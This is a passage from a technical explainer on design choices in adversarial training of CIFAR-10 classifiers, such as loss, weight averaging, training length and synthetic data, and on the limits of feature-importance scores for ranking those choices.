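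The nearly equal gains in the two data settings do not fit the pattern in the grid, where the loss mattered less with synthetic data. This may be because the grid includes recipes with one or two attack steps, where the two losses may differ more. The benefit of other losses does depend on the data. MART was 1.13 points better than standard training without extra images but 0.16 points worse with them. Making the attack in TRADES maximize cross-entropy instead of the usual KL divergence added 0.85 points without extra images but subtracted 0.47 points with them.

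*A Guide to Robust Generalization*, a 2025 study of robust fine-tuning, found that the advantage of TRADES was clearest in large networks. In the table above, that advantage shrinks slightly as width increases, so it is unclear how the loss and network size interact.

### Weight averaging and training length

Averaging the weights of successive checkpoints acts roughly like averaging their predictions. This helps if the checkpoints are about equally accurate but make different mistakes. Rebuffi and colleagues compared three checkpoints from a single training run that used CutMix. On the 10,000 test images, each checkpoint made about 888 errors that neither of the other two made, although their overall accuracies were nearly equal.

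They therefore expected averaging to help more when robust overfitting is mild, because later checkpoints are then as good as earlier ones. Averaging raised robust accuracy from 53.66% to 54.44% with random cropping, which allows overfitting, and from about 52.5% to 57.5% with CutMix, which largely prevents it. Their result with no augmentation does not fit this explanation. Overfitting should be worst there, yet averaging raised accuracy from 42.27% to 49.74%.

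Weight averaging can help or hurt depending on the decay rate, which sets how much of the old average each update keeps. In the experiments of Gowal and colleagues, a rate of 0.995 added 1.30 points without extra images and 0.73 with them. A rate of 0.999 added 1.41 points without extra images but subtracted 1.25 with them. Training with extra images used batches eight times as large and fewer updates, so the same rate averaged over a much longer part of training.

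The grid cannot separate the effects of averaging and training length, but other experiments varied only the length. In the table, the first two columns of scores come from Gowal and colleagues, and the last comes from Wang and colleagues.

| Epochs | CIFAR-10 only | 500,000 extra photographs | 20 million synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 49.89% | 53.20% | – |
| 200 | 50.80% | 57.37% | – |
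| 400 | 50.16% | 58.41% | 63.69% |
| 800 | – | 56.98% | 65.66% |
| 1,600 | – | – | 67.14% |
| 2,400 | – | – | 67.31% |

Longer training helps only when there are enough images. Without synthetic images, Wang and colleagues lost 1.44 points by going from 400 to 800 epochs, even though they kept the best checkpoint of each run. With 20 million synthetic images, they gained 1.97 points.

By a rough estimate from these figures, the longer schedule should contribute about 0.3 points to the grid's schedule effect without extra images, and averaging about 1.3. With extra images, the longer schedule should contribute about 5.2 points and averaging about 0.7. The input that Debenedetti and colleagues call EMA may therefore mostly measure training length in the half of the grid that uses extra images.

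By the same estimate, the schedule should matter more with synthetic data, but the reported results show the opposite. Batch size may explain part of the conflict. With extra images, Gowal and colleagues used batches of 1,024, so 100 epochs gave only about 4,900 weight updates, compared with 39,000 in the other setting. The network may have needed more updates.

### Amount and quality of synthetic data

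Extra images have the largest effect of the six choices, and much of that effect comes from preventing robust overfitting. Wang and colleagues varied the number of synthetic images while keeping the network, the 400-epoch schedule and the number of updates the same.

| Synthetic images | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
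| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 5 million | 64.05% | 64.05% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

The gap between the best and last checkpoints disappears at about half a million images. This supports the overfitting explanation for the pattern in the grid, which could not be tested with the grid alone. The first million images add 9 points to the best checkpoint and 18 to the last.

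The next 49 million synthetic images add only 1.2 points. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the network's limited capacity, but the training schedule must also contribute. Training for 400 epochs of 50,000 images, with 70% of each batch synthetic, uses only about 14 million synthetic images, so most of the 50 million never appear. Larger datasets help when training is longer and the network is larger, as in the run that reached 70.69%.

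Training can use far fewer generated images if their quality is higher. A WideResNet-28-10 trained for 400 epochs with one million images from the diffusion model EDM scored 63.35%. In the 2021 study of generated data by Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, reaching 63.38% with the same architecture took 2,000 epochs and 100 million images from an older diffusion model.

Wang and colleagues also varied the quality of EDM's images by changing the number of generation steps. Robust accuracy was 57.78% at an FID of 35.54, 62.81% at 2.48 and 63.35% at 1.82, and even the worst images gave much higher accuracy than training without generated images.

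However, a formula that measures data quality only by FID can rank datasets in the wrong order. EDM can generate images of a requested class, which then serves as the label, or generate images without a class, which must be labeled separately. Images generated without a class gave 62.45%, less than the class-based images, even though their FID was better (1.96 versus 2.48), probably because the class-based images had more accurate labels.

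The mixing factor also matters. Gowal and colleagues got 59.36% robust accuracy when extra photographs made up 70% of each batch, 58.41% at 50% and only 51.79% at 10%, where the extra photographs added just one point. Increasing the number of extra photographs from 200,000 to 500,000 added 1.83 points, but going from 500,000 to a million lowered accuracy by 0.23 points, probably because the additional ones fit the ten classes less well.

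Plentiful data can reverse the effects of settings outside the six inputs. Rebuffi and colleagues found that CutMix raised robust accuracy by 3.06 points without extra images, but Wang and colleagues found that it lowered robust accuracy by 0.54 points with a million synthetic images. In one experiment without extra data, Pang and colleagues found that larger batches at the same learning rate lowered robust accuracy by more than six points. With five million synthetic images, increasing the batch size from 128 to 2,048 raised robust accuracy from 63.90% to 65.50%.

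*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) trains classifiers to match a diffusion model's internal representations of images. This improved adversarial training consistently across settings and datasets. A predictor for such recipes would need an input for how training uses the diffusion model, in addition to the number of images.

### How far the effects add up

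If the effects of single changes add up, a developer can forecast the robustness of a combined recipe without a complicated predictor. Gowal and colleagues also trained networks that combined their best settings, which allows a test. One used WideResNet-34-20, TRADES, SiLU, weight averaging and a batch size of 512, without extra images. Measured separately against the same baseline, these changes add 2.11, 1.11, 0.60, 1.51 and 0.88 points. Adding all five gains to the baseline gives a forecast of 57.0%, and the network scored 56.8%.

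The same calculation works with extra images. It predicts 62.3% for a WideResNet-28-10 with TRADES, SiLU, weight averaging and a larger share of extra images. The network that combined these choices scored 62.8%, but it also used a newer set of extra photographs, which could account for the difference.

Pang and colleagues combined label smoothing, softplus and a different batch normalization mode. Based on their separate effects, the expected gain was 0.8 points, but the combination gained almost nothing. Chance could explain the discrepancy, since there was only one run per recipe.

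Within one data setting, an additive model may predict robustness closely for recipes with ten attack steps. The large interactions are between the data and the training length, and between single-step attacks and the settings that trigger a collapse. The ranges in the table below cover the CIFAR-10 experiments on WideResNets described above, most of which used early stopping.

| Design choice | Typical effect in points | Main interaction |
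|---|---|---|
| Size, from WideResNet-28-10 to 70-16 | +2 to +3.5 | Largest with tens of millions of images and long training |
| Activation, from ReLU to GELU or SiLU | −0.1 to +1.1 | Larger with extra images |
| Loss, from standard to TRADES | +1 to +2 | Weight decay can outweigh it |
| Attack steps, from 2 to 10 | +3 to +4.5 | Somewhat larger with extra images |
| Attack steps, from 10 to 1 | −17, or a collapse to 0% | Step size, starting perturbation and training length |
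| Weight averaging | +0.7 to +1.5 with random cropping | Robust overfitting and the decay rate |
| Training length, from 100 to 400 epochs | +0.3 without extra images, +5 with them | Amount of data and number of updates |
| Synthetic data, from none to 1 million images | +9 | Early stopping, since the last checkpoints differ by 18 |
| Synthetic data quality, from FID 35.5 to 1.8 | +5.6 | Accuracy of the labels |

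## What feature importance can and cannot show

Controlled comparisons give the effect of a design choice in percentage points. A feature importance score is less direct, because it measures how much a predictor relies on an input. Debenedetti and colleagues computed a score for each of their six design choices and hypothesized from the ranking that synthetic data, the training loss and the number of parameters drive progress in robustness.

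They do not name the kind of importance score they used, and describe it only as showing how useful each input is to the predictor. This omission matters because different scores can give different results for the same data. The most likely candidate is split gain, which many gradient-boosting libraries report by default. Lukasik and colleagues, who ranked zero-cost proxies in the same way, did name their score.

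### Four kinds of score

Split gain, also called impurity importance, comes from the fitting process itself. When a tree splits a group of recipes into a left and a right part, the squared error falls by

$$\text{gain} = \frac{n_L\, n_R}{n_L + n_R}\,(\bar r_L - \bar r_R)^2$$

Here n_L and n_R are the numbers of recipes in the two parts, and r̄_L and r̄_R are their average errors before the split. An input's importance is the sum of the gains from all splits on it, which measures how much the input helped to fit the known scores. In the three-recipe example that introduced boosting, the first tree split on synthetic data and cut the squared error from 62 to 8, a gain of 54. The second tree split on the loss, for a gain of 18.4. Synthetic data gets 75% of the importance and the loss gets 25%.

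Permutation importance starts from a finished predictor. The analyst shuffles one input's values among the recipes and measures how much worse the forecasts become:

$$\mathrm{PI}_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[L\big(y_i, f(x_i^{\pi,j})\big) - L\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big)\Big]$$

L is the forecasting error, usually squared, and x_i^{π,j} is recipe i with a shuffled value for input j. The importance score measures how much one particular predictor depends on the input, which is why *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) calls it "model reliance". The analyst should compute it on held-out recipes, because even random noise can look important on the data used for fitting (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024, *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*).

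Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. For p inputs, the share of input j is

$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{S \subseteq P\setminus\{j\}} \binom{p-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[v(S\cup\{j\}) - v(S)\big]$$

P is the set of all inputs, and v(S) is the payoff when only the inputs in S are known. φ is the average change in v when input j is added, taken over every order in which the inputs can be added one at a time (720 orders for six inputs). If v is the predictor's accuracy, φ is the input's share of that accuracy. If v is the forecast for a single recipe, φ is the number of points the input adds to or subtracts from that forecast, and is called a SHAP value. Analysts often rank inputs by their average absolute SHAP value over all recipes.

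Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) divides up the variation in the scores. Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2014), in *An Efficient Approach for Assessing Hyperparameter Importance*, applied it to hyperparameters. For each option θ_j of a design choice, let a_j(θ_j) be the average score over all combinations of the other choices, and let f_∅ be the average over the whole grid. Then

$$f_j(\theta_j) = a_j(\theta_j) - f_\varnothing, \qquad V_j = \operatorname{mean}\big[f_j(\theta_j)^2\big], \qquad F_j = \frac{V_j}{V}$$

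V is the variance of all the scores, so F_j is the share of V that choice j explains by itself. The variance that these separate effects leave unexplained is divided among pairs and larger groups of choices, and all the shares add up to 100%.

### An invented example

Suppose a laboratory tests only two design choices and gets these robust accuracies. The numbers are invented.

| | Standard loss | TRADES |
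|---|---|---|
| No synthetic data | 50 | 54 |
| Synthetic data | 59 | 60 |

The overall average is 55.75. Recipes with synthetic data average 59.5 and those without it average 52, which is 3.75 above and below the overall average, so synthetic data accounts for a variance of 3.75², or 14.06. The averages for the two losses are 57 and 54.5, which is 1.25 above and below, so the loss accounts for 1.25², or 1.56. Adding both effects to the overall average still misses every score by 0.75, so the interaction accounts for 0.75², or 0.56. The total variance is 16.19, of which about 87% comes from synthetic data, 10% from the loss and 3% from the interaction.

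The other scores divide the same four results differently. The table assumes a predictor that reproduces all four exactly.

| Score | Synthetic data | Loss | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional ANOVA | 87% | 10% | 3% |
| Split gain (one tree, first split on data) | 87% | 13% | – |
| Permutation importance | 87% | 13% | – |
| Shapley shares of the variance | 89% | 11% | – |
| Average size of the SHAP values | 75% | 25% | – |

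Much of the difference between the scores comes from how they treat the interaction. Split gain assigns it to whichever input the tree splits on later, permutation importance counts it in full for both inputs, and Shapley shares divide it equally. The last row differs most because it does not square the effects. On average, synthetic data adds 7.5 points and TRADES adds 2.5, a ratio of three to one, which squaring turns into nine to one. All five scores rank synthetic data first here, but they could rank two choices with similar effects in different orders.

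The percentages do not show how much TRADES will help a particular recipe. TRADES adds 4 points without synthetic data and 1 point with it, and a share of 10% corresponds to neither. If the laboratory keeps only the runs without synthetic data, or only the runs with it, the choice of loss accounts for 100% of the variance, even though TRADES adds 4 points in the first case and 1 point in the second. An importance of 40% in one grid and 20% in another therefore does not mean that the choice has twice the effect in the first.

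The scores in the table also don't show whether a setting raises or lowers robust accuracy. If TRADES lowered robust accuracy by the same amounts, its share would not change. In the 2020 study by Gowal and colleagues, without extra images, replacing ReLU with SiLU raised robust accuracy by 0.60 points, while replacing it with ELU lowered it by 1.60. In a grid with ReLU and one alternative, the activation function would account for about seven times as much variance if the alternative were ELU rather than SiLU. A developer who read importance as a recommendation would therefore be more likely to switch to ELU, the harmful change.

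The averages behind an importance score show the direction and size of an effect. In the functional ANOVA, f_j(θ_j) has a sign and is in percentage points until it is squared to compute the score. Individual SHAP values also keep their sign. In the example, the forecast of 60 for the best recipe is 4.25 points above average, of which synthetic data contributes about 3.4 and TRADES about 0.9.

A design choice can matter even if its average effect is zero. Ewald and colleagues give the example of two coin flips and an outcome that is 1 if exactly one of them lands heads. Neither flip alone helps to predict the outcome, but together they determine it. If the TRADES loss helped small networks exactly as much as it hurt large ones, functional ANOVA would give the loss a main-effect share of zero and attribute its whole effect to its interaction with network size. Permutation importance would be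 high for both loss and size, but it would not show that they matter only in combination.

### Why split gain favors inputs with more levels

Split gain also tends to overrate inputs with many possible values. A tree can split on the loss in only one way, TRADES against standard, but the five settings for attack steps offer four thresholds, and the tree uses the best of them. Even if neither input had any effect, each of the five possible splits would reduce the squared error a little by chance, and the tree would choose the one with the largest reduction. If the five reductions were independent, it would choose attack steps four times out of five. The thresholds overlap, which reduces this advantage but does not remove it.

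*Bias in random forest variable importance measures* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2007) compares choosing the best of many possible splits to running many statistical tests and reporting only the best result. The paper simulated 120 observations with five inputs, one continuous and the others with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. When none of the inputs had any effect, impurity importance strongly favored the continuous input and those with many categories. In another simulation, only the two-category input mattered, changing the probability of the outcome from 30% to 70%, but impurity importance failed to identify it.

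The problem is worse for their inputs, which are unordered categories, than it would be for attack steps. A tree can divide such categories into any two groups, so four categories allow seven splits and 20 allow more than half a million. Attack steps are ordered, so a tree can split them only at the four thresholds.

In the same simulations, permutation importance was right on average and gave useless inputs values near zero. But it varied more for inputs with many categories, so a single analysis could still be wrong. When the two-category input changed the probability from 40% to 60%, an ordinary random forest ranked it first in only 41% of runs. A forest that chooses its splits by statistical tests and draws its samples without replacement ranked it first in 73%.

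Gradient boosting has the same bias. *Unbiased Gradient Boosting Decision Tree with Unbiased Feature Importance* (Zhang, Zhang and Li, 2023) reports a simulation in which a two-level input had a small real effect, while a six-category input and a continuous one had none. Split gain ranked both useless inputs above the real one. Part of the reason is that the formula for gain contains a square and so can never be negative, which means a useless input collects a little importance every time a tree splits on it. The paper's method chooses the splits on one set of rows and measures the gain partly on another, which brings the average score of a useless input to zero. *Feature Importance in Gradient Boosting Trees with Cross-Validation Feature Selection* (2021) instead changes how the trees choose their splits, and *The revival of the Gini importance?* (Nembrini, König and Wright, 2018) offers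 a fast correction for random forests.

This bias probably did little to distort the top of the ranking of the six design choices. At the first split, which divides all 224 fitted recipes, a useless two-option input would remove on average 1/223 of the squared error, or about 0.4%. Even the best of four thresholds on a useless input would remove less than 2%. The bias grows further down the trees. The fifth split in a row divides groups of about 14 recipes, and there a useless two-option input removes about 8% of the error within the group. The order of the weakest inputs is therefore less reliable than the order of the strongest.

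The bias also works against most of the published result. Synthetic data and the loss ranked above attack steps, even though they have only two options each and attack steps have five. The number of parameters has four values, so the bias may have contributed slightly more to its place in the top three.

### How the tested options change the ranking

Even a score without this bias depends on which options the experimenters chose to include. *HyperSHAP* (Wever, Muschalik et al., 2025) shows this with an artificial problem in which one hyperparameter has two options and another has ten, and exactly one option of each adds a point to performance. Setting either one correctly gains one point, but the variance due to the first is 0.25 and the variance due to the second is only 0.09, because nine of its ten options perform equally badly. Having more options lowers the score here, whereas it raises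 split gain.

For example, Gowal and colleagues measured robust accuracy for 1, 2, 4, 8 and 10 attack steps, each with and without extra images. These ten results form a complete grid, so functional ANOVA requires only simple averages.

| Runs included | Attack steps | Extra images | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five step counts | 73% | 27% | under 1% |
| Without the single-step runs | 15% | 84% | 1% |

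Leaving out single-step training reverses the feature importance ranking, because nearly all the importance of the number of attack steps comes from that option's poor results. A developer who has enough compute for ten steps would never use single-step training.

These results also make the published ranking somewhat surprising. In controlled comparisons on CIFAR-10, going from two attack steps to ten typically adds 3 to 4.5 points, while switching to TRADES adds one or two. Yet Debenedetti and colleagues include the loss, but not the number of attack steps, among the three inputs they single out. Perhaps the choice of loss matters more in recipes with one or two steps, which make up two fifths of their grid, or perhaps their single-step networks did less badly than those of Gowal and colleagues. Comparing averages in the public data would show whether either explanation is right.

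A hyperparameter's importance can depend heavily on which configurations are analysed. Klein and Hutter (2019), in *Tabular Benchmarks for Joint Architecture and Hyperparameter Optimization*, trained networks with two hidden layers in all 62,208 combinations of nine hyperparameters, four times each. Across the whole grid for one dataset, the learning rate had the highest importance, but a few combinations with enormous errors dominated the variance, so each hyperparameter's individual share was small. When they kept only the best 1% or 10% of configurations, other hyperparameters became important too.

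In another experiment, the researchers changed one setting at a time, starting from the best configuration. Doubling the learning rate raised the error by only 0.7%. Switching the activation function from ReLU to tanh raised it by 34% when done in one layer and by 40% when done in the other. A developer who already has a good configuration needs this local information much more than an average over thousands of bad ones.

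*Hyperparameter Importance Across Datasets* (2017) notes that functional ANOVA is designed for results from a single dataset. All 320 robust networks were trained on CIFAR-10, so the ranking of their hyperparameters might not hold for larger images or more classes.

### When experimenters set the options

Ewald and colleagues give the standard warning that feature importance reveals associations, not causes. In their example, symptoms can help a doctor predict a disease, but treating the symptoms does not cure it. Finding out what an intervention would do takes experiments or other causal knowledge.

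The grid of 320 networks, however, is an experiment. Debenedetti and colleagues chose which networks to train with TRADES, and the 160 trained with it match the 160 trained without it in every other setting. The difference in average robustness between the two groups therefore estimates the average causal effect of TRADES for this grid, code and dataset.

The estimate would also be precise, even though each recipe has only one run. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.7 points, the difference between two averages of 160 networks has a standard error of 0.02 to 0.08 points. The effect of TRADES within one data setting compares 80 networks with 80 others, so its standard error is 0.03 to 0.11 points. For the difference between two single networks, the standard error is 0.3 to 1 point.

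Measuring hyperparameter importance does not require a predictor. Hutter and colleagues fitted a random forest before applying functional ANOVA because they usually had results for only a small part of the space. Klein and Hutter had a complete grid and computed the averages directly. The same is possible for the 320 networks, and would avoid both the choice of importance score and any errors in the fitted trees. It would also use all 320 results, while the published scores come from a predictor fitted to 224.

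The number of parameters is one of two inputs, out of six, whose importance needs careful interpretation. It stands for four networks that differ in depth and width, and the largest is both deeper and narrower than the second largest. A high importance for this input therefore does not show that the number of parameters itself matters. The grid allows two cleaner comparisons, since WideResNet-28-10 and 34-10 differ only in depth, and 34-10 and 34-20 differ only in width.

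The other input is EMA, and here the grid cannot separate two possible causes.

| | No EMA | EMA |
|---|---|---|
| 100 epochs | 160 networks | none |
| 400 epochs | none | 160 networks |

The difference between the two groups combines the effect of averaging, the effect of longer training and any interaction between them. A better importance score could not separate these effects, because the data include only two of the four combinations of averaging and training length. The other controlled experiments suggest that training length accounts for the larger part of the difference when there are extra images.

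Adding the number of epochs as a seventh input would only create confusion, because it always changes together with EMA. The trees could use either one and might divide the split gain between them in any proportion. Leaving out either one and refitting the predictor would make that input look useless, since the other would supply the same information. Shuffling either one would produce recipes such as 400 epochs without EMA, for which the predictor has no data.

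New results could separate the effect of averaging from that of training length, possibly without new training. Averaging does not affect how the original weights are trained, so if those weights were saved from each 400-epoch run, testing them would supply one of the missing combinations, 400 epochs without averaging. Otherwise, those 160 networks would have to be trained again, which would take about 8,000 GPU hours. They ran for four times as many epochs as the other 160, so they account for about four fifths of the grid's total of more than 10,000 hours.

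### Pools of published models

Much research on design choices uses models that other people have already trained. The warning about causes applies in full there, because nobody arranged for the choices to be balanced. Liu and colleagues, for example, studied 92 open language models with 11 million to 110 billion parameters. Using other inputs in addition to model size and amount of training text cut the prediction error by 3% to 28%. The additional inputs therefore carry information about performance, but this result does not show that changing them would change performance.

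If developers adopted a new way of encoding word positions around the time they began filtering their training text more carefully, a regression could attribute the benefit of the filtering to the encoding. Liu and colleagues mention such time effects, and also that companies choose which models to release. They call their analysis observational and write that causal claims need experiments.

Model size and the amount of training text strongly influenced the forecasts on every benchmark, according to the team's SHAP values. A larger share of code in the training text raised the forecasts for programming and lowered them for several language tasks. Architectural choices unrelated to size mostly had minor effects. Because the sign of a SHAP value shows whether a feature raised or lowered a forecast, the team could form specific hypotheses to test in its own training runs.

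They also checked for publication bias, since researchers are more likely to publish a design that did well. After a statistical correction, three popular architectural choices were associated with gains of about 1.5 to 3.4 percentage points. The correction adjusts for results that look too good because of noise, but it cannot account for models that nobody released.

Correlated inputs also make permutation importance unreliable. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) give the example of a medical model that uses both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column creates records of pregnant men, and the importance score then depends on whatever the model predicts for them. In a pool of language models, shuffling the number of parameters could similarly give a model with a hundred layers the parameter count of a tiny one.

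In a simulation with ten inputs, five had equal effects on the outcome. When all the inputs were independent, random forests, neural networks and linear regression ranked them correctly. When two of the five had a correlation of 0.9 with each other, the forests and neural networks ranked these two above the other three, and often above an input with a larger effect. Linear regression still ranked the inputs correctly because it extrapolates sensibly into regions without data.

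Importance scores from shuffling inputs can mislead for linear models too. In a simulation by Ewald and colleagues, two inputs were almost exact copies of each other and had nothing to do with the outcome. A regression gave one a coefficient of 0.36 and the other −0.36, which cancel out as long as the inputs move together. Shuffling either one broke the cancellation, so both looked important.

*Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) proposed one remedy, shuffling an input only among cases with similar values of the other inputs. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) developed further methods that reduce or eliminate this kind of extrapolation. These methods change the meaning of the score, however. A conditional score measures what an input adds when the others are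 already known, so an input with a close substitute gets a low score even if it has a large effect.

In a complete grid, the six inputs are independent, and shuffling one only produces other recipes from the same grid. Permutation importance is therefore much more trustworthy for the 320 networks than for the RobustBench leaderboard. Debenedetti and colleagues cite the leaderboard as support for their findings, but it is a pool of published models, so it provides weaker support than a second grid would.

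### Which claims a ranking supports

An importance ranking is a reasonable way to decide what to study next. *From Black-Box Tuning to Guided Optimization via Hyperparameters Interaction Analysis* (2025) recommends Shapley-based scores for choosing which hyperparameters to tune and which interactions to examine. The table lists some claims a reader might want to draw from the ranking for the robustness grid.

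| Claim | Does the ranking support it? | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor relies heavily on the synthetic-data input | Yes | – |
| Forecasts within the grid would hardly suffer without the lowest-ranked input | Probably | Refitting without that input |
| TRADES is better than standard adversarial training | No, the score has no sign | The two averages of 160 networks |
| Switching to TRADES will help a particular recipe | No, the score averages over recipes | The pair of runs that differ only in the loss |
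| Weight averaging matters | No, training length changed with it | Tests of the unaveraged weights |
| Better synthetic images would help | No, the grid has only one set of images | Experiments that vary image quality |

Even the first two claims are about one fitted predictor. Another that forecasts equally well might rely on different inputs, so *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* proposes reporting the range of importance over all predictors that perform about as well. For the grid, a simple version is to repeat the random split a hundred times and see how often the ranking changes, which would take minutes.

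Claims about what drove past progress are harder to support, because they depend on the order in which researchers made the changes. In the invented example, progress is the rise from 50 (standard loss, no synthetic data) to 60 (TRADES and synthetic data). If the field adopts TRADES first, the loss contributes 4 points and the data 6. If it adopts synthetic data first, the data contributes 9 points and the loss 1. The real order was closer to the first case, since TRADES appeared in 2019 and the synthetic images in 2021. In that case the loss contributes 40% of the improvement, far more than its 10% share of the variance.

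A design choice may have driven little past progress only because another choice had already provided much of the same benefit. Wever and colleagues examined a tuned language model and found that most of its improvement over the default settings came from the learning rate. But when they measured how much each hyperparameter could have contributed, momentum (how much of the previous update carries over into the next) was equally important. The tuning program had improved the learning rate, so much of the benefit momentum could have provided was no longer needed.

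The range of the grid also limits what the ranking can show about past gains in robustness. The grid's best network scored 60.14%, while the published record at the time was 71%. Much of the difference came from recipes with far more synthetic images, and better ones, than any recipe in the grid, so the ranking cannot show how much each hyperparameter contributed to it.

Within the grid, one can compute directly how many points each change to a recipe contributed. For example, one could start from an early recipe with WideResNet-34-10, ReLU, the standard loss, seven attack steps, the short schedule and no synthetic images, and end at the recipe that scored 59.92%, which differs in all six choices. Debenedetti and colleagues have already trained all 64 recipes that can arise from changing these choices one at a time in any order, including the two ends. Their measured scores are enough to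 compute each change's contribution in the historical order and its Shapley average over all 720 orders.
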